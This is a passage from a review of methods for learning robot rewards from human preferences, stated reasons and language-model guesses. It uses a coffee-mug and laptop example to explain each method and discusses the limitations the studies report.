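Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, have people work out the features by questioning their own objectives. To avoid treating means as ends, the person lists what they want from a task and asks why each item matters, until the answers are things they want for their own sake. In the mug example, "keep the mug away from the laptop" would become "keep the laptop dry". The person then chooses something measurable for each objective, such as the amount of coffee on the keyboard.

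Some of these measurements may be expensive, so the second step looks for cheaper substitutes in a diagram of causes and effects. A variable is covered if the robot measures it directly or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose measuring spilled coffee costs 10, while measuring its two causes costs 1 for the cup's tilt and 2 for the cup's closeness to the laptop. Measuring both causes is cheapest, at a total of 3. Shi and Knox show that a standard algorithm for network flows finds the cheapest set of measurements even in large diagrams.

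The third step learns the weights from comparisons. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method chooses questions that rule out roughly half of those remaining. It can invent options to compare, such as a tilted mug far from the laptop and an upright one close to it. This would help in the kitchen, where no real path separates the mug's tilt from its distance to the laptop.

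Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen variables may cause trouble. For example, coffee reaches the laptop only if the cup is both tilted and close, but no weighted sum of tilt and closeness is zero when only one is present and positive when both are. A reward built from these simple variables can therefore miss what the person wanted. Someone would have to add a feature that combines them, as calibrated features do for context.

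The method also treats every answer as correct, so a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. In the first section, a person with a weight of 4 on laptop distance chose the direct path about 12% of the time. At that error rate, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is about 8%. Shi and Knox present the framework as a process with supporting theory and leave testing it with people to later work.

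### Asking people for their reasons

People can also explain their choices as they make them. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real users in a car-racing game. The method first learns a simulator from recordings of earlier drives. A user then drives in the simulator for a few minutes, compares pairs of short clips and marks whether safety was the reason for each choice.

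The reason a user gives for a preference changes the training target. The target might be a 75% probability of choosing the preferred clip for an ordinary preference, and 100% if the other clip was unsafe. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 75% corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, while a target of 100% pushes the difference up without limit. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that these justifications can make the car drive significantly more safely, or prioritize the kind of safety the user chose, but that this can reduce performance or other kinds of safety.

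However, this kind of justification doesn't identify which feature made the clip unsafe. If the cars that leave the road in the clips are also usually fast, the reward model may learn to penalize speed strongly.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected more specific reasons. For 350 pairs of simulated robot paths, human annotators chose the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". One network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The researchers then added its learned reward to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal without collisions.

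With the combined reward, the robot succeeded in 77.5% of its attempts, compared with 67.5% for the hand-written reward alone. The second robot had no human data, so this comparison shows the benefit of the human data as a whole, not of the reasons specifically. The design also connects reasons to rewards only loosely, because the two predictions share only their early layers. The network could correctly predict "safe clearance" as the reason and still base the reward on path length. A penalty like the one in *Masked IRL*, applied when the reward depends on features the person didn't mention, would connect the two more closely.

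### The typical person and the unusual one

All three language-guided methods by Peng's groups assume that a language model can predict well what people care about. In the kitchen, the demonstrations fit laptop distance and uprightness equally well, so the model's probabilities determine which feature the robot uses. Suppose the model gives laptop distance a probability of 95% and uprightness 5%, and these probabilities match how common each preference is. The robot will then be right about 19 people in 20, but wrong about the one who only wants a level cup, however many times that person demonstrates in the kitchen.

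If this person chooses the close, upright path five times in the new room from the earlier example, Bayes' rule raises the probability that uprightness matters from 5% to about 95%. If the robot had used the language model's guess to mask out uprightness completely, no amount of evidence could restore it. This is a strong reason to treat the guess as a starting point instead of a filter.

Peng's groups accept much of this objection. They write that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match the behaviour the person wants, and that text from the internet doesn't represent people's preferences around the world. Their main reply is that the robot can ask the person when the model is uncertain. Asking helped in the study with 12 people, but that result also supports the objection, since GPT-4's best guesses did worse than the participants' own answers.

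Asking doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. The scenarios without questions all involved sensible, common preferences, such as avoiding hot stoves, so they couldn't test for this failure. People's preferences may also differ more than these scenarios suggest. For example, the 12 people who taught calibrated features disagreed about how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from it.

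Contrasting demonstrations can sometimes reveal an unusual preference. Someone who believes that steam damages phones might carry hot coffee around their phone but iced coffee over it. "Avoid electronics" explains the first path but not the second, so a language model given both could suggest that heat or steam matters. If the person only carries hot coffee, "avoid electronics" explains every path, and the demonstrations don't reveal the concern about steam.

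Using the language model to interpret what someone has said is safer than using it to guess what they left out. The 242 preferences in the *Masked IRL* simulations included odd ones, such as wanting the mug close to the laptop. Because the instruction named the feature, the language model didn't have to judge whether such a wish was likely. But the researchers report only averages over many preferences, so the results don't show how well the method handled the odd ones.

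GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes about words and colours. But even a more capable model can't infer from a task description alone that this person is unusual.

### From a word to a measurement

Once a language model has identified the right feature, the robot still has to measure it. The simulators provided this information directly, as exact coordinates or as labels for every object in the image. On the real Spot robot, most failures with the first two methods happened because the software detected an object but couldn't describe it properly. A robot that mistakes a closed laptop for a book will carry coffee over the laptop, even if it has correctly inferred that the person wants to protect electronics.

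For LGA, Peng and colleagues assume that software can pick out each feature in an image and that people can put it into words. They say that relative position, for example, may be hard to express in text. ALGAE's prompts avoid some of these difficulties by asking only for features that code can calculate from positions and rotations, but this excludes features such as how nervous a movement makes someone.

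The same words can also mean different things to different people, as they did when the robot in Merker's study mentioned distance to the laptop. A language model could supply the name of a feature, and the person could then give a trace, moving the arm to show what they mean by it.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

People may also be mistaken about why they chose something. In Movva's study of chatbot preferences, many raters' explanations matched none of the features the sparse autoencoder found in the answers. Nayak and colleagues' training method treats every ticked reason as correct.

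A robot could check someone's stated reason for a choice with two more comparisons. If they say they chose a path because it stayed clear of the laptop, the robot can show them two paths that differ only in distance from the laptop and two that differ only in height. If they have no preference in the first pair but consistently choose the lower path in the second, height better explains their choice.
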